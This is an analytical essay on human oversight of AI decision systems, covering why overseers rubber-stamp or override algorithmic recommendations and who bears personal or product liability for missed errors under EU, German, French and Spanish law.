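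Which of these is safer for the officer depends on the agency's rules. Suppose the officer has read a file and thinks there is a 70% chance that the flag is false. Normally, a wrong decision carries a penalty of 10 in blame, and escalating the file carries a penalty of 4 in lost time and annoyed superiors. Under a second rule, the officer must justify clearing a flag in writing, which adds a penalty of 3, but can excuse a wrong decision to uphold it by pointing to the system, which reduces the blame to 2. Under a third rule, clearing a real fraudster carries a penalty of 50. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the rules matter. The table gives the officer's average penalty for each choice.

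| Rule | Uphold the flag | Clear the flag | Escalate | Safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for either mistake | 7 | 3 | 4 | Clear |
| Clearing needs reasons, following is an excuse | 1.4 | 6 | 4 | Uphold |
| Clearing a real fraudster is punished most | 7 | 15 | 4 | Escalate |

The applicant's file is the same in all three rows, but the officer acts on what it shows only under the first rule. Under the second rule, the officer does best to uphold the flag even if certain it is false, since that means a loss of 2, while justifying a clearance means a loss of 3. Nothing in the file could change the decision, so the officer has no reason to open it.

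Under the third rule, the officer clears a flag only if more than 92% sure that it is false. Escalating a difficult case is responsible, but if every officer escalates most files, senior staff have little time for each one and applicants wait longer. If senior staff refuse to take the files, the officer upholds the flags, because the officer expects less blame for upholding them than for clearing them.

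Officials can also protect themselves by doing nothing. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* includes inaction among the ways public officials avoid useful decisions for fear of personal loss. In the benefits office, a doubtful file might stay at the bottom of the pile until someone else has to deal with it.

### Judges and algorithmic recommendations

A change in Kentucky law offers unusually good evidence that a recommendation can affect decisions without giving the decision-maker new information. Judges there decide by phone, within minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. Court staff could already tell them whether a simple points-based tool rated the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not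 change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among people just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40%. This estimate accounts for the law also making judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who were accused of minor offences, had no risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without any tool.

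Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can show that release would have been safe. After 2011, a judge criticized for releasing someone could point to the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure what judges feared. Some may have done what the legislature wanted, or preferred not to give a reason.

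In Kentucky, this protection from blame made judges more lenient. A fraud flag is a recommendation to be strict, so the same protection would encourage a benefits officer to stop payments.

Public pressure can also make judges more likely to follow an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little.

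Defensive acceptance does not always make decisions worse. Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites a finding that 90% of judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. An agency whose officers were that bad at overriding would make fewer mistakes if fear stopped them from doing it. But the agency would then be paying for oversight that corrects nothing, and no officer would be willing to clear an applicant who had been wrongly flagged.

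### Managers and doctors

Fear of blame affects decisions even where nobody expects a lawsuit. Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Four-fifths admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more.

The managers tended to report fewer defensive decisions if their team looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). Of the examples they gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. Unlike doctors, most managers did not see legal consequences as an important motive. The survey relied on volunteers and on what they were willing to admit, so the true numbers may be higher. It also can't show that a team that looks for someone to blame causes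 defensive decisions, since managers who often decide defensively may also describe their colleagues more harshly.

American military hospitals allow a stricter test, because active-duty patients treated on base cannot sue for malpractice, while their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, made this comparison and also studied the closure of base hospitals, which moved many patients from care where they couldn't sue to care where they could. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The largest difference was in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue received 22% less testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). An unnecessary test is rather like defensive escalation, because the doctor postpones a decision in order to collect evidence that would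 help in court.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to do less. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found that immunity from lawsuits increased the use of caesareans, again without measurable harm. The size of these effects may differ outside the military, where doctors are less likely to receive a salary and patients are less healthy on average than those on active duty. Neither study involved AI.

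### What professionals fear about AI

There is much less direct evidence on people who use AI at work. A systematic review, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. In an international survey, *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, only 41.6% of respondents felt that responsibilities and liabilities were clear, and 81.4% feared that people would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection.

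In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about what would happen if they disagreed with a tool that flags patients at risk of suicide. One expected to be at fault for trusting the machine if a patient died. Another asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" An interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) said that some judges hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" when they next run for office.

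*Explainability matters* predicts that doctors who can't see how an AI reached its advice will have an incentive to follow it whether or not it is accurate. This is plausible, especially since mock jurors tend to judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's standard advice than for accepting it. But most doctors in the systematic review said they expected to rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if they disagreed with the AI, though they may act differently at the end of a long shift.

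Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten American physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians thought using their own judgement was still the best way to protect patients and themselves, but they worried that people in a busy hospital would default to the AI's decision. Mansi and Riedl suggest that how doctors respond to the AI's advice depends on what they believe about the law. Those who expect blame for rejecting the advice may hesitate to overrule it, while those who expect blame whatever they do may ignore the AI altogether.

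These beliefs are often wrong. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and hardly changed their estimates after the rules changed. An agency that wants its officers to act less defensively therefore has to convince them that they are safe, which may be harder than protecting them.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

Rules that leave only one safe decision might also change how much responsibility overseers feel. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter constraint, in which the software allowed some participants only one action. The 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone in difficulty, for example from strong wind or a low battery, and had seven seconds after each video to choose an action. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions selectable and greyed out the rest. The correct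 action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

After this crash, participants with one selectable action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The overall difference among the four groups was also significant (H = 98.87, p < 0.001), but this statistic doesn't measure how large the differences were on the seven-point scale. The groups also differed in how much they thought they had caused the crash (H = 58.58) and how well they thought they understood or could have foreseen it (H = 18.56).

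It is unclear whether participants with one option shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's abstract, their judgements of the AI and its developer did not change. But in the results section, Faas and colleagues report a significant difference in judgements of the AI (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), specifically between the groups with one and six options. They found no significant difference in judgements of the developer.

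People with several options felt more responsible for the final crash than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. Feeling responsible is therefore weak evidence that a person had any power over the outcome. An agency could exploit this by giving an officer two buttons but no useful information. The officer might then accept blame for errors they had no real chance of catching.

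The experiment does not show that feeling less responsible makes people careless. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only at the end, and participants with one option made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds because the AI had left them only the right answer. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives some reason for concern about longer use. People with one option found the task less meaningful, and the gap grew over the ten rounds, although their motivation did not differ significantly. Among people with a choice, each additional point on the autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. But they learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous rather than the reverse.

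### Would overseers stop caring without a personal stake?

People who have nothing to lose may stop caring about their decisions. In the basic model, an officer who gains nothing from being right makes no effort. Real people have other motives, and the military doctors did not measurably harm their patients when lawsuits were impossible. But those doctors still had a personal stake, because they could lose their reputation or their job.

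Having a personal stake doesn't guarantee better checking either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts in AI outputs, some with help from another AI. The researchers offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the AI's help. A threat of blame might affect people differently than a bonus, but it would not have helped these people if they made mistakes because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

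Professional tennis shows how moderate, predictable accountability can affect decisions. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call. The Hawk-Eye camera system then shows the crowd where the ball landed and overturns the call if it was wrong. An overturned call causes the official some embarrassment, but for the first couple of years Hawk-Eye's data did not count in officials' evaluations. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards.

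There is no sign that officials took less care when the system would correct some of their mistakes. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the kind of mistake they made clearly changed. They wrongly called balls in 8.6 percentage points more often when the ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called balls out 4.1 points less often when it landed up to 20 mm inside.

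The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call causes more trouble. It stops the rally, so after overturning it the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue. Officials seem to have avoided the more awkward mistake, much as the benefits officer does in the payoff table. Tournaments did not adopt review at random. Officials also made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's, so they could not use its advice as an excuse, as a benefits officer can use a flag.

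The tennis results suggest that mild accountability does not necessarily make people careless, but that they will notice which mistake gets them into more trouble. The agency could avoid favouring one decision by penalising officers for leaving files unread, a form of process accountability. As with seeded errors, officers would then have the same reason to check however rarely the AI errs. They could also always avoid the penalty by reading the files, whereas even a careful officer will sometimes miss a false flag.

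## Who is personally liable under EU and national law

Doctors often misjudge their legal risk, and overseers of AI may well do the same. A benefits officer in the EU has little reason to fear a fine under the AI Act or a damages claim from the applicant, and is more likely to face dismissal or a disciplinary hearing. Someone who oversees a dangerous machine could go to prison.

### Whom the AI Act addresses

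The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for organising oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system. If the system seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't define "support". This ought to include enough time to read a file, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, which an agency could cite to defend a tight schedule.

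A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text of Article 99 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Authorities set the fine based on factors including whether the deployer was negligent and what organisational measures it had taken. The benefits agency may not be fined at all, because each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. German law already exempts most public authorities from fines under the GDPR.

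The officer is not a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that employees who work under an organisation's instructions and control are not separate deployers. An organisation also remains the deployer if freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control. The Commission wrote these non-binding guidelines for Article 50, which covers matters such as labelling deepfakes, but the same definition of deployer applies throughout the Act.

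The Commission also planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It had not yet published them when it issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May, and apparently still had not by early December.

### When an individual is a deployer

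An individual can also be a deployer, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 13* confirms, unless they use the system for purely personal purposes. In the Commission's reading, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. A self-employed radiologist who buys an AI tool to read scans is therefore both deployer and overseer, and must personally meet the duties in Article 26. The maximum fine for small businesses is the lower of the two limits, so a radiologist with a turnover of €300,000 would risk at most €9,000.

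The law is less clear about a benefits officer who secretly uses a private chatbot subscription to judge who is committing fraud. The officer might count as a deployer, having chosen the tool and how to use it for a purpose that isn't personal. The officer could even take on the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, those duties fall on anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. The wording doesn't exclude an individual officer, though lawmakers probably didn't have one in mind.

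National law may also extend an organisation's duties to some of its staff. In Germany, authorities can fine managers for breaching the organisation's duties as though those duties were their own. The same applies to people expressly appointed to fulfil such duties on their own responsibility. It is unsettled whether this rule covers the duties in Article 26. If it does, it would not affect an officer who only reads files, but it might affect a "head of AI oversight" whom the agency appointed just so that someone held the title.

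### Compensation under national law

A fine goes to the state and does not compensate an applicant who has fallen behind with the rent. Compensation still depends mostly on national law, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the new Product Liability Directive mainly concerns manufacturers.

The GDPR is an important exception. Under Article 82, people can claim compensation from a controller that breaks the data protection rules, for instance by disguising an automated decision as a human one. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the CJEU held that a controller can't escape this liability just by blaming an employee who failed to follow instructions. The benefits agency therefore would not escape liability just by showing that the officer was careless.

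Under ordinary national rules, a victim typically has to prove harm, fault and a causal link between them (Botero Arcila, 2023, *AI Liability in Europe*). Fault means falling short of the care the law expects. Courts usually judge this by what a reasonably careful person in the same role would have done, so an officer can be at fault without intending harm.

The main German rule on negligence protects interests such as health, freedom and property, but generally does not cover purely financial losses. Someone who loses a loan offer because a bank employee upheld a false warning may therefore have no negligence claim against that employee, even if the employee was very careless. German state liability does cover such losses, which is why it matters so much to the benefits applicant.

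### Employers and employees in Germany and France

Through vicarious liability, the law often makes employers pay for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work. The employer may then seek recourse, which means recovering some or all of the money from the employee. Germany and France both protect employees, but at different stages.

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's claim against the employee | Possible if the employee was at fault | Usually barred if the employee stayed within the assigned task |
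| Victim's claim against the employer | Possible, but outside contracts the employer can escape by proving careful selection and supervision | Possible, and proof of careful supervision is no defence |
| Employer's recourse against the employee | Nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, usually everything for gross negligence or intent | Only if the employee intended to harm the employer |

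The German scale comes from the labour courts. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court extended it from especially risky jobs to all work done for the employer. The reasoning is that the employer organises the work and profits from it, so it should bear part of the risk of mistakes. For ordinary negligence, a court divides the loss according to factors such as the danger of the work, the employee's pay and whether the employer could have insured against the loss.

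Even for gross negligence, a court may reduce the employee's share if the loss is far out of proportion to their pay. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court decided the case of a cleaner who tried to silence an alarm in a radiology practice and instead pressed the button that shut down the MRI scanner's magnet. The damage came to tens of thousands of euros. She earned €320 a month, and the court limited her liability to a year's pay, €3,840. Employers that give overseers a stop button should perhaps consider this case when deciding how much training to provide.

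This scale applies only between employer and employee. A German victim can still claim the full amount from the employee, who must then ask the employer to cover its share. If the employer is insolvent, the employee may have to pay the full amount.

French law protects the employee earlier. The *Costedoat* case of 2000 concerned a helicopter pilot who sprayed herbicide that drifted onto a neighbour's land. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, held that an employee who stays within the limits of their assigned task isn't liable to third parties. In 2001 it made an exception for employees convicted of an intentional crime, even one the employer had ordered. A French bank employee who carelessly approves an AI's mistake would normally owe nothing to the customer or the bank.

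The French rule is more lenient toward overseers and makes it clearer to victims whom to sue. It removes one financial reason to check carefully, but the German rule provides only a weak one. An employee who rarely hears about errors, and who would pay only part of the cost of the few that are discovered, gains little by reading another file.

### Public officials

Under the German constitution, the state or public body that employs an official is usually liable when the official breaches a duty in exercising public authority, and the applicant can't sue the official personally. The state can recover the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An applicant who carelessly fails to use an available appeal that would have prevented the loss gets no compensation, which is harsh on people who are ill.

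French law distinguishes a fault of the service from an official's personal fault. The public body pays for a fault of the service, and the applicant need not identify which employee was at fault. Officials can be personally liable for a personal fault, which includes acting out of malice or for private gain, and some inexcusably serious failures. If the public body has already compensated the victim, it can seek to recover the money from the official.

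Spain also has victims claim compensation from the public body, which must then seek repayment from officials who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This common approach protects officials who make ordinary mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the public body learns anything from paying, since the money comes from taxpayers and the manager who set the caseload doesn't have to contribute.

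### What the shields do not cover

All these rules are about money, and none of them prevents a prosecution. Germany is in one respect harder on individuals than France, because its criminal courts can convict only people, while French courts can also convict companies. Companies in Germany can still face regulatory fines. Since 2000, French law has also required a more serious fault to convict a person who only indirectly caused an accidental death or injury, which might help an overseer who fails to stop a machine.

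A criminal court decides whether an individual is guilty, so it may convict someone much more easily than it can fully explain how the work was organised. In 2016 a Bavarian court sentenced a train dispatcher to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide after two trains collided on a single-track line, killing twelve people. The dispatcher had been playing a game on a phone. No AI was involved, but prosecutors could treat a distracted overseer of AI in the same way, as they did Vasquez. Uber, by contrast, settled the civil claim with Herzberg's family, according to the Harvard law journal's JOLT Digest.

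A benefits officer is unlikely to face such a trial. Prosecutors would have to show that stopping a payment caused someone's death or injury, and that the officer could have foreseen it.

Discipline and dismissal are the more common risks, because employers can act on carelessness that falls well short of gross negligence. A German federal agency can discipline a civil servant with a fine of up to a month's salary. France's labour code forbids employers to fine employees, so a private French benefits insurer couldn't lawfully charge staff for each missed error. It could still dismiss an employee who kept missing errors if it could show a real and serious reason.

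Professional bodies may also discipline people who fail to check an AI's output. Courts have repeatedly punished lawyers for filing documents containing precedents that an AI had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and in 2025 the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators over fictitious citations. These lawyers were penalised personally for failing to check what an AI had written, although they were not overseers of high-risk systems.

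Self-employed reviewers have the least protection. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that the law treats some overseers as final decision-makers, some as system operators and some as inputs in a supply chain, with different consequences for accountability. A freelancer who checks outputs for several companies resembles a supply-chain input. The AI Act doesn't treat such a freelancer as the deployer, but the French rule that shields employees and the German rule that scales their liability to their degree of fault aren't designed for independent contractors. When a German public body uses a private contractor to exercise its powers, it may make the contractor reimburse compensation it has paid because of the contractor's ordinary negligence, which it couldn't do with its own official. An agency that outsources the checking of flags can therefore move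 more of the risk onto the reviewer, who may also have less access to the files.

### When a signature is not enough

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spain and France in *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). She argues that fault rules can take account of how little control an overseer had, but that courts have to look beyond who signed the decision. They should consider whether the overseer was really able to control the process and used that ability.

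Silva Urdaneta proposes four material conditions of control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. These overlap with the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. The possibility of contradiction is a useful addition, because an officer may be able and authorised to clear flags but work for a manager who treats every clearance as lost savings. Silva Urdaneta does not count records that let someone reconstruct the decision as a fifth condition, because they help to prove control without creating it.

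To establish liability, the victim must also show that the poor oversight caused the loss, which can be hard if even a careful overseer might have missed the error. Suppose a hospital employee barely looks at a scan that an AI has wrongly cleared, and the patient suffers €100,000 of harm that a proper look would have had a 60% chance of preventing. French courts can compensate the patient for the lost chance, here €60,000. German courts generally award all or nothing, and 60% is normally too low to prove causation, so the patient might get nothing unless the mistake was serious enough to reverse the burden of proof.

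Under Silva Urdaneta's approach, the deployer or provider isn't automatically liable if the overseer lacked control. A court must find out who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. This is fair but expensive for an applicant who has no access to the agency's staffing plans or the provider's code. Liability also depends on national rules for employers. Spain's civil code lets an employer escape liability by proving that it took proper care, although courts rarely accept this. It also lets an employer that has paid damages recover them from the employee. In France, an employer can't escape liability by proving proper care, and recovering damages from the employee is almost impossible.

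### Who answers for automation bias

An overseer who trusted the system too much could argue that lawmakers foresaw this error, since the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to the University of Hagen's project *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, the risk is greatest where people make many similar decisions, and expertise doesn't protect them.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers also have a duty to address automation bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it. They read Article 26's requirement of "competence, training and authority" together with Article 14, and conclude that deployers must act on the causes they control. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that evidence of the bias can be evidence that the organisations failed in their duty.

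Automation bias is hard to prove. One wrong decision is rarely enough, since a person can misread a file for many reasons, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route. An expert could check what the overseers were told about the bias and look at the time stamps on their decisions. If every officer approves flags in two minutes, the agency's organisation is probably to blame. The case against an individual officer is stronger if only that officer takes two minutes and colleagues with the same caseload take twenty.

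Sometimes people can't agree on the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats a hiring system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This breaks the provider's rule, but the employer may still judge the process fair because the numbers are so small, and a court applying EU discrimination law need not follow either. False fraud flags are easier to settle, because someone can eventually establish where the applicant lived.

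A provider worried about its own liability might also design the system to encourage overrides, leaving the deployer and the affected people to bear the consequences of wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act does not make the overseer answerable for the bias.

### The benefits officer with two minutes per file

Suppose the officer gets two minutes per file and upholds a false flag caused by an old address. The applicant wins an appeal three months later and receives the missing benefit, but has meanwhile paid €2,000 in bank charges and interest on an emergency loan.

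Once Article 26 applies, the agency has probably breached it by not giving the officer the necessary support. Public bodies must also describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. If the agency promised in that assessment that officers would examine every file, its schedule contradicts the promise.

In Germany the applicant would claim the €2,000 from the state. The agency could hardly use the workload as a defence, since the Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state can be liable for delays caused by understaffing a land registry. The state could recover the money from the officer only if the officer had been grossly negligent, which is very hard to find in someone who followed their employer's timetable. In France this looks like a fault of the service, and the officer would pay nothing.

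The officer can still reduce the risk of being held personally responsible by objecting to superiors. German civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful must tell their superior, and then the next superior up. If both confirm the order, the civil servant must normally carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for its lawfulness. The officer could argue that a two-minute limit prevents the agency from investigating claims properly, which the law requires. A short email making this objection could help the officer more in a later disciplinary hearing than evidence about psychology.

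### The same officer with time and a warning

Now suppose the officer has twenty minutes per file. The agency has warned staff in writing that the system mixes up applicants who have recently moved, and the applicant's new address is on the first page of the file. The officer upholds the flag without opening the file.

All four of Silva Urdaneta's conditions are met, and the officer didn't use the control they had. The causal link is also simple, because anyone who opened the file would have seen the address. The German state would still pay the applicant, but it could now argue that the officer was grossly negligent and demand the €2,000 from them. If the officer had handled 50 files this way, with similar losses, the bill could in principle reach €100,000. A French public body would find it harder to recover anything, because even serious carelessness at work often remains a fault of the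 service. In both countries the officer should expect disciplinary action.

The agency also knew that the system confused addresses, so Article 26 may have required it to inform the provider and suspend the system, rather than just send a memo to staff.

### What the courts have yet to settle

Article 26 doesn't apply to any system before December 2027, so no court can yet have punished a breach of it. Courts will have to decide whether "support" includes giving overseers enough time, and how a breach affects claims for compensation. Silva Urdaneta treats Articles 14 and 26 as potentially relevant to the standard of care in civil law, but not as creating liability by themselves. In Germany, breaching a protective law can be a basis for damages, so a court there might award them for a breach of Article 26 if it decided that the article is meant to protect individual applicants.

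It is also unclear how much care the law should expect from someone overseeing a machine that is usually right. A court could find an overseer negligent for following a system's flag without reading it, or for overruling a system with a better record than their own. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should distinguish between oversight set-ups when it assigns responsibility, because they can fail in ways the human can't control, and the human may otherwise become a scapegoat.

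Evidence may be deleted before anyone answers these questions. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, while a German applicant typically has three years to claim damages. If an agency keeps the decision with the officer's name on it but deletes the logs after six months, it may destroy the time stamps that would have shown how little time the officer had.

Ordinary national law already applies to people who oversee AI, so a local court may have ruled on an overseer's liability without the case attracting attention. The best-known cases are of little help in determining an employee's liability for damages. No reviewer was a defendant in the Amsterdam case against Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty in Arizona, so no jury decided how much of the fault was hers.

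## How human oversight affects the provider's liability for defective products

Someone injured by an AI system's mistake may be able to claim from the company that made the system as well as from the overseer's employer. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, governs claims against the company. It makes liability strict, so the company must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. A company that pays for the errors an overseer misses has less to gain from blaming the overseer.

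### Software becomes a product

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 rules. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by including software in its definition of a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud. Under recital 13, AI providers, as defined in the AI Act, should count as manufacturers. An organisation that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a hospital that builds its own AI system. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

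The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products. However, a system that is substantially changed by an update or by its own continuous learning counts as a new product, so a system that a hospital bought years ago can come under the new rules.

The 27 Member States must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least four have passed laws to do so. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria did not yet have a government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly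 against a private company and has to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A nurse misses a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that recommends drug doses, and a nurse reviews each recommendation before giving the drug. A patient needs an antibiotic that can damage hearing in high doses. The patient's kidneys have begun to fail, so the safe dose is much lower than usual. The latest blood test shows this, but the software uses last week's result and recommends the full dose. The nurse doesn't notice the error and gives the full dose, which permanently destroys much of the patient's hearing and causes losses of €200,000.

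The patient must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. A nurse who overlooks a wrong dose is also a third party, so if the patient proves their case, the provider owes them the full €200,000, even when a court thinks the nurse was mostly to blame.

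The 1985 directive already contained this rule, but it was of little use to people injured by software while it was unclear whether the directive covered software. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury split the blame between the company and the driver. Under the EU rule, the driver's share would not have reduced what a manufacturer in Tesla's position owed the victims.

For the provider to be liable, the defect must still be one of the causes of the harm. If the nurse had spotted the error, written down the right dose and then filled the syringe wrongly, the software would not have caused the overdose and the provider would owe nothing.

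### When the overseer is the one hurt

An overseer's mistake can reduce compensation if the overseer is the victim. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Suppose a factory worker is supposed to stop a robot arm when it behaves oddly, but is looking at a phone when the arm swings the wrong way and breaks the worker's shoulder. If the losses are €100,000 and the court puts 40% of the fault on the worker, the manufacturer pays €60,000. A colleague standing nearby, who had no duty to watch the robot, would receive full compensation for the same injury.

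Article 13(2) also covers the fault of anyone "for whom the injured person is responsible". National courts will have to decide who that includes. A farmer who is run over by a self-driving tractor might lose part of the claim because the employee the farmer paid to monitor it was not watching. A patient isn't responsible for a nurse in this sense, so the nurse's fault would not reduce the hospital patient's claim.

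### Whether a defective system can be safe because a human checks it

The provider can't use the nurse's mistake to reduce its liability, so it will do better to argue that the software was not defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions and the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product.

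The provider could argue that its software was meant to be used with human checks. Suppose it recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases, and the manual tells nurses to compare every dose with the latest blood test. If nurses catch 95% of these errors, 50 dangerous doses per million recommendations reach patients. If they are busy, rarely see an error and catch only 40%, 600 do. The software is the same in both cases, so whether the public can expect more safety from it depends partly on how many errors the court assumes nurses will catch.

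Recital 31 strongly supports the patient here. In it, the European Union says that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a user of machinery losing concentration. Nurses reviewing doses aren't operating machinery, but it would be odd to treat a machine operator's lapses of attention as foreseeable and not those of a nurse approving the 150th dose of a night shift. A provider will also find it hard to call over-reliance unforeseeable when the AI Act requires it to help overseers remain aware of automation bias.

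Not all inattention counts as foreseeable. If a ward installed a script that approved every dose automatically, a court would probably call that unreasonable misuse. A caseload too large for nurses to check properly is harder to classify, because the hospital sets it but the provider may have encouraged it. A provider that advertises "review in ten seconds" can't easily argue that it expected nurses to spend two minutes on each dose.

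Under Recital 31, a warning also cannot make a defective product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen telling staff to verify every dose is not enough. But Article 7 requires courts to consider instructions, and the same line could be either an instruction or a warning. A sensible test is whether the nurse could realistically follow it. If the screen shows the date of the blood test and highlights any newer test, the provider has designed a check that a nurse can carry out. If the nurse has to open another program to find out which test the software used, the line mainly protects the provider.

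None of this means a product is defective whenever someone might fail to catch its mistakes. A court would probably give a lot of weight to how easily the provider could have prevented the harm, for instance by blocking any recommendation based on an outdated test. A provider also has a much better defence if it planted errors among realistic cases and found that nurses caught nearly all of them than if it simply assumed they would.

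Some providers will point out that patients suffer fewer overdoses with the software than without it. Being safer than a human is not a defence under the directive, but a court could take it into account. If the provider sold the software specifically to prevent overdoses, the court could also count the software's failure to prevent one against the provider, because Article 7 lists such a failure among the relevant circumstances.

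A provider of dosing software should fail if it argues that a dose recommendation is information and therefore not a product. Recital 13 does exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper with a harmful health tip about grated horseradish was not a defective product. But the recital expressly covers AI systems and harm that software causes when it runs.

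### Whether breaching Article 14 proves a defect

Under Article 10(2)(b), the court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm they suffered. The burden then shifts to the provider, which can rebut the presumption by showing that the product was safe. The recitals do not mention Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, and no court has yet heard a case under the new directive.

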